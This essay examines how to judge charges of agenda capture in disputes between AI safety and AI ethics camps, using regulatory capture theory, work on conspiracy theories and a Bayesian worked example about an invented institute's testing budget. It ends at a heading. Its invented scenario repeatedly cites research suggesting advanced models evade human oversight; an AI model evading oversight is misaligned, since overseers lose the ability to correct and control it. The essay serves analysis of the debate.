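# Telling principled disagreement from capture in disputes over AI risk priorities

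## What a charge of capture claims

In the study of government, capture means that a special interest has steered a body's decisions away from the public interest and towards its own. The textbook case is a regulator that ends up serving the firms it oversees. Political scientists and economists developed the idea between the 1950s and the 1970s, mostly by studying railways, airlines and broadcasting. People have since used it in disputes over which AI risks deserve money, staff and political attention.

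In disputes over AI risk priorities, the accused is often a research field, charity, conference or loose movement rather than a regulator. The alleged problem is agenda capture, which is capture of what a body, field or movement works on rather than of a particular rule. The rival explanation is principled disagreement, a difference over priorities that rests on different evidence, forecasts or values and would remain if nobody gained from it. Someone who alleges capture is claiming that principled disagreement explains at most some of the priorities. This is a claim about causes, so it needs the kind of evidence such claims usually require.

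### Who accuses whom

The two camps in this dispute are usually called the safety side and the ethics side, but both labels are stereotypes. The safety side prioritizes catastrophic risks from advanced AI, including loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop a system. The ethics side prioritizes harms from systems already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and harms to workers. Some researchers work on both sets of problems, and members of each camp disagree among themselves about how likely the harms are, what governments should do and whether to take money from AI companies. A charge of capture against either camp will therefore fit some of its members much better than others.

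Each camp accuses the other, or bodies that have moved towards the other, of capture. On the ethics side, Kayser-Bril (2026) says in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, that company executives talk about the end of civilization to draw politicians away from documented harms (the distraction claim). The safety side complains that outside pressure widens the agenda until little effort remains for catastrophic risk (the dilution claim).

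A third kind of accuser opposes AI regulation, or at least central regulation by government, and makes the charge against both camps. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers in a hurry to protect the public from AI may expose it to capture instead, because the experts they turn to work for the dominant companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar case against a central regulator and adds that the process "need not be a corrupt one", since officials who know less than the firms find it hard not to defer to them. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, uses the theory of "bootleggers and Baptists", named after the two groups that both wanted liquor shops closed on Sundays, one for profit and one from conviction. In its version, sincere campaigners change how lawmakers see a problem,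 and industry lobbyists then bend the resulting rules.

Some of the loudest warnings about capture in AI policy have come from companies and investors who would gain from lighter rules, and researchers who study capture have questioned their sincerity. On its own, though, that suspicion is an argument from motive, and the same argument would discredit nearly everyone in the dispute.

### One budget, four explanations

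In an invented case, a public institute that tests AI systems spends its whole testing budget on discrimination audits, which check, for example, whether a hiring tool scores equally qualified men and women differently. Within one year, a donor who worries about loss of control gives the institute a large grant, and outside researchers publish results suggesting that advanced models evade human oversight more readily than most people had thought. The institute then moves half its testing budget to loss-of-control tests.

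In the mirror case, the institute starts with its whole budget on loss-of-control tests. It receives a grant from a donor who worries about discrimination, reads new results showing that systems in use discriminate more than most people had thought, and moves half its budget to audits. In both cases, the institute ends up dividing its budget equally between loss-of-control tests and audits.

The first institute's move could be explained in four ways. It may be capture, where the donor used the grant to pull the institute towards the donor's own interest and away from the public's. It may be ordinary influence, where the donor argued a case, the staff found it persuasive, and the public lost nothing. It may be honest reprioritization, where the staff read the new results and would have moved the money without the grant. Or it may be error, where the staff misread the results and the public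 is now worse served, though nobody intended this.

Unlike the other explanations, capture requires both that the move went against the public interest and that a special interest brought it about. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a study of industry influence on AI policy in the United States, bases its definition on the same two conditions. It explicitly excludes policies that fail without any industry involvement, as well as policies that industry lobbied for and got but that leave the public no worse off. Wei, Ezell and colleagues regard some industry participation as inevitable and even desirable, since firms have technical knowledge that officials lack.

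Actual cases will have mixed causes. The grant might account for a third of the institute's shift and the research for the rest, and the staff might have read the research too generously because the grant had already inclined them to agree with it. So an accuser has to say roughly how much of the change the special interest caused.

### Three requirements

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) gives the most careful account of what someone alleging capture must show. Political scientist Daniel Carpenter and economic policy historian David Moss edited the volume after claims of capture multiplied during the financial crisis of 2007–2009, most of them with little evidence. By their definition, an industry captures regulation when it consistently or repeatedly directs that regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interests, so one bad ruling is not enough. This must also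 happen "by the intent and action of the industry itself".

The word "industry" here also stands for other interest groups. Carpenter and Moss note that labour unions or activists can capture a regulation, for instance when they value safety or the environment more than the public does. In disputes over AI, the captor can be a philanthropic foundation or an advocacy coalition as well as a technology company, so an accuser who looks only at companies overlooks part of the definition.

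Carpenter and Moss draw three requirements from the definition. The first is that the accuser must provide a defeasible model of the public interest. They use "defeasible" to mean that someone could show the model to be false, so an account that is true by definition doesn't qualify. They also mean that a claim about the common good is a claim about values and that nobody can be certain of it, so whoever makes it must defend it publicly, where others can dispute it. They don't say which model is right. The accuser may measure the public interest by, for example, what democratic majorities repeatedly choose or the calculations of welfare economics, but must commit to the chosen measure.

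Accusers often skip this step. Wallach, in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a critical review of the volume, finds an example in the book. One chapter presents the US Food and Drug Administration's attempt to regulate tobacco in the 1990s as a victory over capture, and attributes the opposition to the tobacco industry. But every former chief counsel of the agency also opposed the move, and there were reasons to, since the statute seemed to require removing tobacco from legal sale entirely. The chapter's author thought it was obvious where the public interest lay, so he could hardly see the opponents as anything but tools of the industry.

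The accuser must then show that policy moved away from the public interest, as the model describes it, and towards the special interest. Misconduct alone does not establish this. The Minerals Management Service oversaw offshore drilling in the United States before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, and its staff had accepted excessive gifts and, in some cases, bribes. But Christopher Carrigan, who studied the agency for the volume, found that its preference for energy production had broad public support and matched the mandate that legislators had given it, so the bribes do not explain that preference.

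Finally, the accuser must show that the special interest intended the shift and acted to bring it about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Carpenter and Moss discuss a famous letter from 1892, in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney argued that the railways could make good use of a commission that satisfied the public while supervising them only in name. The letter shows that one interested observer expected the commission to adopt the railways' view. It doesn't establish that the commission did so, though scholars have cited it ever since as proof of capture.

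These requirements are hard to meet. Carpenter and Moss suggest that the case of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines until Congress abolished it, comes closest, but they think proof of industry action is hard to find even there. They accept that their standard may lead people to miss some capture, but reply that over-diagnosis is currently far more common. That reply is reasonable for scholars, who can wait, but less satisfactory for a citizen who has to judge a body now. A competent special interest leaves few documents behind, so requiring proof of intent benefits those who act discreetly. When a component is missing, Carpenter and Moss recommend being careful about what the evidence has established, and this is probably the sensible response. An accuser who can show a harmful shift and a motive, but no action, should present the evidence as grounds for an investigation.

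### Why a beneficiary proves nothing

Many charges of capture consist of little more than the observation that somebody gained. George Stigler, the Chicago economist whose 1971 article founded the economic theory of capture, gave this habit some respectability when he advised researchers to infer a regulation's true purpose from its effects. By that reasoning, a regulation that benefited large firms was meant to benefit them.

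Finding that someone gained from a policy cannot separate captured policies from the rest, because nearly every policy benefits someone. Roger Noll, another economist, warned of "the lurking danger of tautology" in a passage that Carpenter and Moss quote. He pointed out that no government can regulate anything without moving income from some people to others, so a search for winners, and for organizations that represent them, is virtually certain to succeed. The benefit may also have causes other than capture. Carpenter and Moss mention bureaucratic drift, coincidence, mistakes, and regulation that serves the public and happens to suit an industry too.

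In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission declined to widen the broadcast band. Existing stations stood to gain from a shortage of channels, and the decision became a classic example of capture. Moss and Jonathan Decker later reexamined the record, and *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the volume's concluding chapter by Moss and Carpenter, puts the evidence for capture at essentially zero. Listeners, manufacturers and every other major interest group supported the decision because it kept costs down and protected reception. Wallach notes that broadcasters were divided, and that some were the strongest supporters of expansion.

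When the institute moves half its budget to loss-of-control tests, the donor and the researchers who run such tests gain, and companies that sell hiring tools may gain from a lighter audit schedule. When the mirror institute moves half its budget to audits, the other donor and the auditors gain, and developers of the most advanced models may gain from fewer tests of their products. Both decisions have beneficiaries whether or not the staff acted in good faith, so an investigator can use that fact only to decide whose conduct to examine.

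### Strong and weak capture

Even if an accuser meets all three requirements, the body may still be worth having. Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, which harms the public so much that people would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement, from weak capture, which reduces the benefits of regulation but leaves them positive on balance.

In their concluding chapter they express this algebraically. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, C the loss that capture causes, and η the smallest net benefit that would make the regulation worth having. Without capture, the regulation is worth having if B − K ≥ η. Capture is strong if it makes such a regulation no longer worth having, so that B − K − C < η, and weak if it does not. With invented figures of 100 for B, 60 for K and 10 for η, capture is weak if the loss to special interests is 30 or less and strong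 if it is more.

The degree to which an interest has distorted a body's work therefore doesn't settle whether the body still does more good than harm. An excellent regulator can become much worse and still be useful, whereas even slight influence can make a marginal one harmful on balance. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare. If a donor did capture the institute, the remaining audits may still catch discriminatory systems, and the new tests may have some value too. In that case, the remedy is a rule about grants rather than closing the institute.

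The third accuser tends to pass over this distinction. Carpenter and Moss complain that casual claims of capture too often come with a demand to abandon the regulation altogether. They also describe capture in the opposite direction, which they call corrosive capture, where firms weaken or dismantle rules that serve the public. According to Wei and colleagues, most commentators on AI still have in mind Stigler's older model, in which established firms welcome strict rules because the rules keep newcomers out. Someone who holds only that model will see capture in every licensing proposal and overlook that a successful campaign against licensing could also be capture.

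### When the accused has no statute

So far the accused has mostly been a public agency with a legal mandate and an industry to oversee. The mandate helps the accuser because it records what the legislature wanted the agency to do, which is a first approximation to the public interest. The industry also helps, as a short list of suspects whose letters, meetings and donations the accuser can check. Carrigan's analysis of the Minerals Management Service depended on comparing the agency's priorities with its mandate.

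A research field has no mandate. No law sets what share of AI researchers should study discrimination, and no movement's founding document specifies how much its members should worry about catastrophe. Anyone who alleges capture must therefore choose a baseline for what priorities would be without the special interest, and the whole charge depends on that choice because the shift is measured against it.

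Kayser-Bril at least states a baseline. He cites official documents from the United States in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021, which used "AI risks" to mean proven harms and did not mention societal collapse. He contrasts them with a September 2023 speech in which the Commission's president adopted the language of existential risk. Readers can check this baseline, which is a strength. But the older documents record what officials worried about at the time. They show what the public interest required in 2023 only if the officials had been right and nothing in the meantime should have changed their minds, which the safety side disputes. An accuser on the safety side who measures a shift against a personal estimate of the chance of catastrophe would likewise need to show that the estimate is a sound guide to the public interest.

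The captor can be as hard to identify as the baseline. In *AI Policy for Whom?*, Ericson, Carli and colleagues (2025) want to reclaim AI governance from "capitalistic capture". Commercial pressure may well shape the whole field, but an economic system does not itself act, so anyone who wanted to meet the third requirement would have to name particular firms or people and show what they did. Carpenter and Moss anticipated this difficulty in discussing cultural capture, where officials come to see the world as an industry sees it. They treat a change in the intellectual climate as capture only if it harms the public and results from firms' deliberate efforts to bring it about for private benefit.

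Research fields can still be charged with capture. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, extend the concept to academic research and the media. They describe how companies fund laboratories, pay academics who keep their university posts, and control the computing power that much research needs. They include their own field, where large technology companies sponsor the main conferences on algorithmic harms, among them the one where this paper appeared. The ethics side therefore has as much reason as the safety side to ask what its funders want.

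Birhane and colleagues sorted the ways capture can happen into 27 mechanisms, then found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The largest categories included the framing of public debate, where the most frequent narrative was "regulation stifles innovation". A person can repeat that claim because a company pays them to or because it seems true, and counting articles cannot show which reason applies or whether the claim changed a decision. The researchers say that their study is descriptive and does not try to quantify how far capture occurs, so it is best read as a list of places to look for it.

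The most direct evidence on agendas comes from interviews. In January and February 2024, Wei held 17 interviews with AI policy experts for a study with colleagues. The experts included congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and grantmakers, and none then had an affiliation with a company that develops general-purpose AI. Wei showed them a table of ways industry might influence policy and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, compared with 13 for direct advocacy and 10 for the capture of academic research. The researchers use "agenda-setting" to mean that industry plays some perspectives up and others down, sets priorities in policy conversations, or frames problems to its own advantage. One interviewee described workshops where companies help officials decide which harms from AI are salient.

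Fifteen out of 17 is striking, but the sample was small, the interviewees had the list in front of them, and the figure counts opinions about influence. Most of the same experts did not believe that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time, and the researchers warn that accusations made while a debate is still going on can be premature.

Wei and colleagues count it as possible capture when regulation over-emphasizes some policy goals and neglects others, and one of their examples is a poor trade-off between safety and justice. This is close to what the safety side and the ethics side say about each other. But a charge of over-emphasis presupposes a correct balance between goals, and the experts interviewed for the study did not even agree on which goals AI regulation should serve. Across 17 interviews they named 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other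 goal came up in more than seven. Experts who don't agree on a list of goals are unlikely to agree on how to weight them. The R Street Institute also presupposes a correct balance when it describes a policy agenda as "disproportionately biased" towards potential harms.

Whether the institute's budget looks skewed, and in which direction, depends on the baseline. In both versions, the institute ends with half its budget on audits and half on loss-of-control tests. Someone whose baseline is 90 per cent audits will say that loss-of-control work gets 40 percentage points too much, while someone whose baseline is 10 per cent audits will say the same of audits. So far they disagree only about priorities, perhaps in an entirely principled way. Either could turn the disagreement into an accusation by adding that the donor's grant must explain the difference between the actual budget and their baseline.

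To support that accusation, the accuser would have to defend the 90 or the 10 with reasons open to refutation, and then answer questions about the grant. Did the donor attach conditions? Had the staff drafted the new budget before the money arrived, or before the research came out? Would the research alone have moved them? Without answers, the outcome is as consistent with legitimate persuasion as with capture. Wallach makes this objection to a chapter that infers capture of the US Department of Transportation from sustained and successful business lobbying. He argues that the data would look the same if business had been "winning arguments legitimately". He also thinks that, in practice, the word "captured" mostly spares accusers from having to explain why a policy is bad, because they can dismiss anyone who defends it as a tool of the special interest, knowing or not.

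## How the charge becomes immune to evidence

Grant letters, dated budget drafts and the staff's own account could support or undermine the claim that a donor captured the institute. Some accusers make the charge self-sealing by counting every possible observation as support, including denial and counter-evidence. Such a charge may still be true. But the accuser would make it just as confidently if it were false, so other people can't use that confidence to judge whether it is true.

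### Doctrines that explain away their critics

The philosopher Karl Popper noticed this pattern as a young man, when he was briefly a Marxist and volunteered with children at one of the psychoanalyst Alfred Adler's clinics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought Freud and Adler had framed their theories so that observations could only confirm them. He was struck by the contrast with Einstein, whose theory had testable implications and would have failed if those had turned out false.

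Popper later accused Marxist philosophers of dismissing criticism of dialectic, the core of their philosophy, by replying that the critic had not understood it. He called a closed system of this kind "a reinforced dogmatism", a phrase Cornforth (1968) quotes in *The Open Philosophy and the Open Society* while defending Marxism against him. A reinforced dogmatist has an explanation ready for why people object, instead of ignoring their objections as an ordinary dogmatist would.

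Popper's complaint can become immune to evidence in the same way. *What is Dialectic?*, a reply that borrows the title of his article, points out that nobody can defend dialectic against him if every defence counts as another example of dogmatism. Anyone who calls a charge of capture self-sealing runs the same risk. An accuser who produces a letter from the donor deserves an answer about the letter, not a claim that accusers always find something.

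In *Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms*, Boudry and Braeckman distinguish two ways a belief system can be protected from criticism. An immunizing strategy is an argument that a defender brings in from outside the system, while an epistemic defence mechanism is part of the system itself. If meeting minutes count against a charge that a donor has captured an organization, the accuser might reply that minutes never show how decisions really get made. That reply is an immunizing strategy, because one could believe in the capture without believing it. If the accuser's theory held from the start that the donor falsifies minutes, the theory already contained an epistemic defence mechanism. Charges of capture easily acquire such mechanisms because they already assume that somebody has a reason to mislead.

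In *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation*, Napolitano (2021) calls a belief in a conspiracy self-insulated when the believer takes the conspiracy itself as grounds for dismissing any contrary evidence that might turn up in normal circumstances, meaning without time travel or mind-reading. In one of her examples, a person thinks that acupuncture cures most common diseases and that drug companies are hiding this. The belief is not self-insulated if the person would lose confidence in it when acupuncture failed to cure their flu. Her analysis applies only to charges of capture that suppose some concealment, as many do, because capture can also happen openly.

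### Untestable claims and untestable believers

Napolitano divides a conspiratorial explanation into a conspiracy claim, about who did what, and a cover-up claim, about the misleading evidence the conspirators have planted. The vaguer the conspiracy claim, the more contrary evidence the cover-up claim can explain away. "Powerful interests are behind the institute's agenda, and they hide it" is compatible with any budget, letter or testimony, so nobody can test it. It also explains very little, since it gives no reason to expect one budget rather than another. "The donor told the director in March that the grant depended on moving half the budget, and the director would not otherwise have moved it" can be tested, because it specifies people, a date and a condition, and emails or the director's calendar could count against it.

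People can still hold the specific claim in an untestable way. If the grant agreement contains no conditions, the accuser says the condition was oral. If the director's calendar shows no meeting in March, the accuser says they used an intermediary, and if the intermediary denies it, the accuser says the intermediary is part of the scheme. Each version is testable, but the accuser replaces it as soon as somebody tests it. Another person could hold the original claim and give it up after seeing the calendar, which is why Napolitano locates self-insulation in the believer's attitude and not in the theory.

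Changing a theory to fit awkward facts can be reasonable if the change exposes the theory to a further test. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, worked out where that planet should be, and found Neptune. The accuser could also make the charge testable by saying who the intermediary was and where the meeting took place. But if the donor and the director spoke alone and wrote nothing down, nobody can check the claim, even though it is specific, and an observer's confidence should stay roughly where it was.

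Napolitano argues that a self-insulated belief in a conspiracy is always irrational. Contrary evidence can leave a rational person's confidence unchanged in two cases. The first is when the person is already certain, but nobody can reasonably be certain of a secret plot. The second is when the evidence is just as likely with the plot as without it, but this could be true of all evidence only if the claim were too vague to predict anything. Other philosophers doubt that many people hold beliefs this rigidly. In experiments published in 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues found that short, evidence-based conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and that even people with entrenched beliefs changed their minds somewhat.

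Most philosophers who write about conspiracy theories are particularists, who think people should judge each theory on its own merits. Noordhof (2025), in *Subcategory Generalism about Conspiracy Theories*, takes a position between particularism and general suspicion, arguing that certain features count against any theory that has them. The five moves below are best treated in a similar way. Each counts against the way someone maintains a charge of capture, but none refutes the charge itself.

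### The accuser's own priorities become the baseline

Working out a baseline is "no mean feat", as Engstrom puts it in *Corralling Capture*, because people can present almost any policy as serving the public. The easy solution is to use one's own priorities as the baseline.

An accuser who wants everything spent on discrimination audits will object to the move to loss-of-control tests whatever the new research on models that evade oversight found, because the accuser chose the baseline without considering that research. In the reverse case, evidence of worse discrimination makes no difference to an accuser who wants everything spent on loss-of-control tests. Both would accept that the institute was independent only if it had not changed its priorities.

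One way to test the charge is to ask the accuser what an honest institute would have done after reading the results. An accuser who says it would have moved a fifth of the budget accepts that the results justified some change, and can argue that the grant explains the rest. If the accuser says it would have moved nothing, whatever the results, then no evidence could change what the accuser expects of an honest institute. That answer may be principled. The accuser may believe, for example, that people whom AI systems are harming now have a claim on a public body that no forecast could outweigh. On that view the institute acted wrongly, but acting against someone's values is not evidence that a donor made it do so.

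### Opposite observations both count

Suppose that after the accusation the institute's director returns a tenth of the budget to audits. The accuser calls this a token concession that disguises the donor's control. If the director had refused, the accuser would have called the refusal proof of that control. In the reverse case, an accuser on the safety side reaches the same conclusion whether the director returns a tenth of the budget to loss-of-control tests or refuses to.

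Company lobbying is a less clear-cut example. *AI Risks*, a 2023 essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, describes the heads of OpenAI and Meta as pushing for regulations that would be expensive to comply with and would restrict competition from start-ups. It also describes large American companies pleading for their general-purpose AI to be exempt from Europe's tightest rules. If a company looks self-interested both when it asks for rules and when it resists them, a reader may suspect that nothing it does could clear it of the charge.

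But both observations fit a more specific hypothesis, that large companies may support rules that cost their rivals more and oppose rules that cost themselves more. If a company lobbied hard for a rule that hurt it more than its competitors, that would count against the hypothesis. Opposite behaviour can therefore support the same charge when the circumstances differ and the charge predicts each response. An accuser who would treat either support for or opposition to the same proposal as proof can't defend the charge this way.

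### Counter-evidence becomes the captor's work

An outside expert reviews the institute's decision and concludes that the research justified it. The accuser then discovers that the expert's university once took money from the donor, and counts the review as further evidence of the donor's influence. When the director denies that the grant had any effect, the accuser replies that a captured director would deny it too. In the mirror case, the expert once worked with discrimination auditors, and the accuser treats the review and the denial the same way.

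There are good reasons for this suspicion. People who capture an organization have a motive to hide it, and some of them fund experts. Birhane and colleagues describe technology companies doing this. *Contrarianism, conspiracy theories, and epistemic forgeries* (2025) adds that people can fake the appearance of official status and mislead experts as well as the public.

Brian Keeley made the general case in a 1999 article on conspiracy theories, which Napolitano quotes at length. Plotters, unlike the chemicals a chemist studies, have an interest in misleading investigators. Keeley argued that it is therefore not ad hoc to expect false data if one supposes that there is "somebody out there actively throwing that data at you". He also pointed out that anyone who insisted on strict falsifiability would have dropped the Watergate and Iran-Contra allegations too early, and might have left both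 conspiracies undiscovered.

Napolitano accepts that believing in a conspiracy justifies some resistance to counter-evidence. Her reply to Keeley depends on where the distrust comes from. She imagines Anna, who believes that vaccines cause autism and that drug companies are hiding it. If Anna already had independent reasons to distrust scientists and journalists, she can reasonably discount what they tell her. But if she had no such reasons and began to distrust a source only when it contradicted her, she is using her belief in the conspiracy to protect that same belief.

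An accuser may reject the institute's reviewer for a reason that doesn't depend on the verdict, such as a current grant from the donor, but should then be willing to reject the same reviewer if the verdict is capture. The accuser should also be able to say whom the donor influences. Otherwise, any evidence against the charge can be explained as part of a cover-up.

Even a reasonable suspicion becomes less plausible as it extends to more people. Suppose the accuser thinks the donor has a one-in-five chance of controlling any given reviewer, and three unconnected reviewers clear the institute. The chance that the donor controls all three is less than one in a hundred. The donor may have a policy of buying reviewers, but then the accuser needs evidence of that policy. Keeley expected people to abandon a theory once it required "more skepticism than we can stomach". Boudry (2022), in *Why We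 Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories*, rejects a theory once it can be saved only by supposing that the conspirators have almost supernatural intelligence and power.

Deferring to people who know more could also limit suspicion. *Genuine Generalism* (2025) defines conspiracy theories as theories that the testimony of such people undermines. Deference helps less in disputes over AI risk priorities, where well-informed people are on both sides and each side questions the other's expertise.

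Doubting a source can at most make its evidence worthless. If the donor could have bought the favourable review, the review is poor evidence of innocence, but it is still not evidence of guilt. Napolitano finds it hard to imagine apparently contrary evidence that is more likely if there is a conspiracy than if there is not. A secret payment to the reviewer would support the charge, but the favourable verdict would not add to that support. A denial doesn't support the charge either, since innocent directors presumably deny capture at least as often as guilty ones.

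Accusers sometimes add that captors change their behaviour when exposed, so a failed prediction is only weak evidence against the charge. Napolitano accepts this for predictions about the cover-up, but thinks the conspirators can't interfere with many predictions about the original plot. The donor can stop writing to the director after the accusation, but can't change whether the staff had drafted the new budget before the grant arrived. If the donor could interfere with every prediction, she says, the right response would be to suspend judgement rather than make the accusation.

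### The mechanism widens until nobody is outside it

The accuser first says that the grant's money influenced the staff who wrote the new budget. When it turns out that they drew no salary from the grant, the accuser says they wanted the standing that comes with work on loss of control, such as invitations to its conferences. When it turns out that they had declined those invitations, the accuser says they had absorbed the outlook of the people around them. In the mirror case, the accuser points first to the grant for audits, then to the prestige of discrimination research, and then to the outlook of the people who do it.

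Any of these explanations may be true of some people. But everyone who works on AI risk, including the accuser and the staff who drew up the institute's original budget, has colleagues and belongs to a professional culture. If a shared outlook is enough to count as capture, the charge applies equally to the institute before and after the move.

Boudry and Braeckman describe a related habit, in which someone switches between versions of a theory and accuses critics of misrepresenting it. They use the philosopher Nicholas Shackel's comparison with a medieval castle, which had a stone tower that was easy to defend (the motte) and open land where people wanted to be (the bailey). In disputes about capture, the motte is the modest claim that funding affects what a field studies, which hardly anyone denies. The bailey is the claim that the donor bought the institute's decision. An accuser who says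 the donor bought the decision, retreats to the general claim about funding when questioned, and repeats the original accusation the following week has never defended it.

Cultural capture, which James Kwak set out in a chapter on the financial crisis in Carpenter and Moss's volume, is the hard case. Engstrom describes it as a "creeping colonization of ideas", through which regulators come to think like the industry. On this account, American officials lowered banks' capital requirements and let them into the securities business partly because the financial industry had convinced them that what was good for Wall Street was good for America. This could have happened without a bribe or a plan, since people can pick up the outlook of those they meet every day without either side intending it.

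When officials come to think like bankers, Carpenter and Moss call it capture only if firms brought it about deliberately. That keeps their definition strict, but the public may be just as badly off when nobody intended the result. An accuser who suspects cultural capture may well be right, but honest persuasion would produce the same evidence, because officials who heard good arguments from bankers would also come to think like them. Engstrom concludes that cultural capture, on closer examination, starts to resemble the marketplace of ideas, in which some ideas win and others lose. He also finds little solid evidence for the older account based on organized material interests.

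Comparing people makes a claim of cultural capture testable. Suppose all the institute's staff read the new results, but only half worked closely with the donor's circle. If only that half came to favour loss-of-control tests, the contact probably mattered. If both halves changed their minds equally, the accuser should be less confident. It would also suggest capture if staff had adopted the donor's beliefs on matters unrelated to the new results. In the mirror case, an investigator could compare staff who worked closely with the other donor's circle with those who didn't. The comparison is imperfect because people who already shared a donor's worries may have sought out its circle, but it could still produce evidence against the accuser's claim.

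### A motive replaces an answer

C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, called this habit "Bulverism" after Ezekiel Bulver, a character he invented. SuperSummary's study guide to *God in the Dock*, the collection that contains Lewis's essay on the subject, explains Bulverism as assuming that an opponent's argument is wrong and attacking the opponent's motives instead of addressing the argument.

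The institute's staff say that advanced models evade oversight more readily than people had thought, and the accuser replies that the staff would say so because of who pays for the tests. In the opposite case, the staff point to new findings of discrimination, and the accuser replies that people who make their living from audits will always find a need for them. Neither reply shows whether the researchers measured evasion or discrimination correctly. Motives are relevant to a charge of capture, which is partly about why people acted, and to a listener who can't check a claim and has to decide whom to trust. But the charge also requires that the new priorities be worse for the public, which motives can't show.

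The essay on Schneier on Security invites readers to "decode the motives" of rival AI camps from their language. It connects people who warn of extinction with Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune and with Elon Musk's reported views on who should have children and who should vote. A commenter called Medo objected that Musk's ideas on other subjects have nothing to do with AI risk, and added that many people worry because they expect human-level AI within ten years, whatever they think about the distant future. The essay also contains arguments, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks's view that existential dangers from AI will not be sudden and that people will have time to change course. Evidence could settle the disagreement between Medo and Brooks, and readers can weigh both views without knowing the motives behind them.

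The philosopher Walter Kaufmann (1959) made this complaint about Popper himself. He objected that Popper, in attacking Hegel, dealt with his opponents' alleged motives as well as their arguments, and he called this practice "as dangerous as it is fashionable".

### Putting numbers on the charge

Let C be the claim that the donor is steering the institute in the way that capture requires. Suppose that an observer gives C a probability of 0.30 before learning what the institute did with its budget. The observer then hears that it moved half the money to loss-of-control tests. A captured institute would very probably have done so, and the observer puts the chance at 0.9. But new results pointed the same way, so the observer thinks that an uncaptured institute would probably have moved too, and puts that chance at 0.8. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence,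 gives

P(C | shift) = (0.30 × 0.9) / (0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.8) = 0.27 / 0.83 ≈ 0.33.

The shift has barely changed the observer's mind because it is only slightly more probable if the charge is true (0.9) than if it is false (0.8). The ratio of these probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, is 1.125. When the ratio is close to 1, an observation should leave people's confidence about where it was, however damning it looks.

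An accuser starts from the same 0.30 and the same 0.9, but thinks an uncaptured institute would have had only a 0.1 chance of moving so much money. The ratio is now 9, and the probability of capture rises to 0.27 / 0.34, or about 0.79. The two people agree about the donor but disagree about whether the research gave an honest institute good reason to move the money, which is a disagreement about AI risk. The figures can be identical in the mirror case, where the accuser thinks little of the new findings on discrimination. A figure of 0.1 may be right if the results are weak, but the accuser has to defend it by discussing the results.

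Studies of regulation often have the same gap. Carpenter (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, notes that several generations of research have found agency decisions correlated with the wishes of the regulated industry. Few of those studies could show that the correlation reflected capture and not, for example, a policy that happened to serve both the industry and the public. We would expect a captured agency's decisions to show this correlation, but how much it supports the charge depends on how often it would appear without capture.

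If the shift raises the probability of capture, the absence of a shift must lower it. On the observer's figures, the chance that the institute would have stayed put is 0.1 if C is true and 0.2 if it is false, so

P(C | no shift) = (0.30 × 0.1) / (0.30 × 0.1 + 0.70 × 0.2) = 0.03 / 0.17 ≈ 0.18.

| | Observer | Accuser |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of capture beforehand | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Chance of the shift if captured | 0.9 | 0.9 |
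| Chance of the shift if not captured | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Likelihood ratio of the shift | 1.125 | 9 |
| Probability of capture after a shift | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Probability of capture after no shift | 0.18 | 0.05 |

Whatever the particular numbers, the accuser, who learns the most from a shift, would also have had to lower their confidence the most without one. The observer expects a shift with probability 0.83 and no shift with probability 0.17. Weighted by those chances, the two possible later probabilities average 0.30, the observer's starting probability. It is therefore inconsistent to grow more confident whichever way the institute acts. If both outcomes justified a figure above 0.30, the observer should have been above 0.30 before hearing about either. An accuser makes this mistake by treating refusals as proof of capture and concessions as attempts to hide it.

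The same method shows how far to discount a funded expert. If a reviewer with no ties to the donor would clear 30 per cent of captured institutes and 90 per cent of uncaptured ones, a favourable review would lower the observer's probability of capture from 0.33 to about 0.14. If a reviewer paid by the donor would clear 90 per cent of captured institutes and 95 per cent of uncaptured ones, a favourable review would lower it only to about 0.31, so an accuser who ignored that review would lose almost no information. But to count the review as proof of capture, the accuser would have to believe that donor-paid reviewers clear captured institutes more often than uncaptured ones.

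Other evidence could move both people a long way. Suppose the staff had finished a draft of the new budget before the donor got in touch, and both people think this is five times as likely without capture as with it. The observer's probability of capture would fall from 0.33 to about 0.09, and the accuser's from 0.79 to about 0.44. They would still disagree, but the accuser would think capture was less likely than not.

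Capture and honest belief can coexist, so "not captured" in these calculations doesn't mean "sincere". The donor may have picked this institute because its staff already worried about loss of control, and the grant may have let them act on a view they held in good faith. Proof of their sincerity would then do little to rule out capture. Proof of capture also wouldn't show that their view was wrong. A letter in which the donor demanded the move might make C almost certain, but it wouldn't change the strength of the evidence that advanced models evade human oversight. A similar letter from the donor in the mirror case wouldn't change the findings about discrimination either.

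## Why opponents look captured, and when suspicion is justified

Most people who say a donor has captured an institute probably believe it, and some have good evidence. But psychologists have found that people tend to see bias in anyone who disagrees with them. An accuser's impression that the staff are compromised is therefore weak evidence unless they can point to something besides the disagreement. Funding may count, because sponsored researchers publish different conclusions, on average, from unsponsored ones.

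### Seeing bias in the other side

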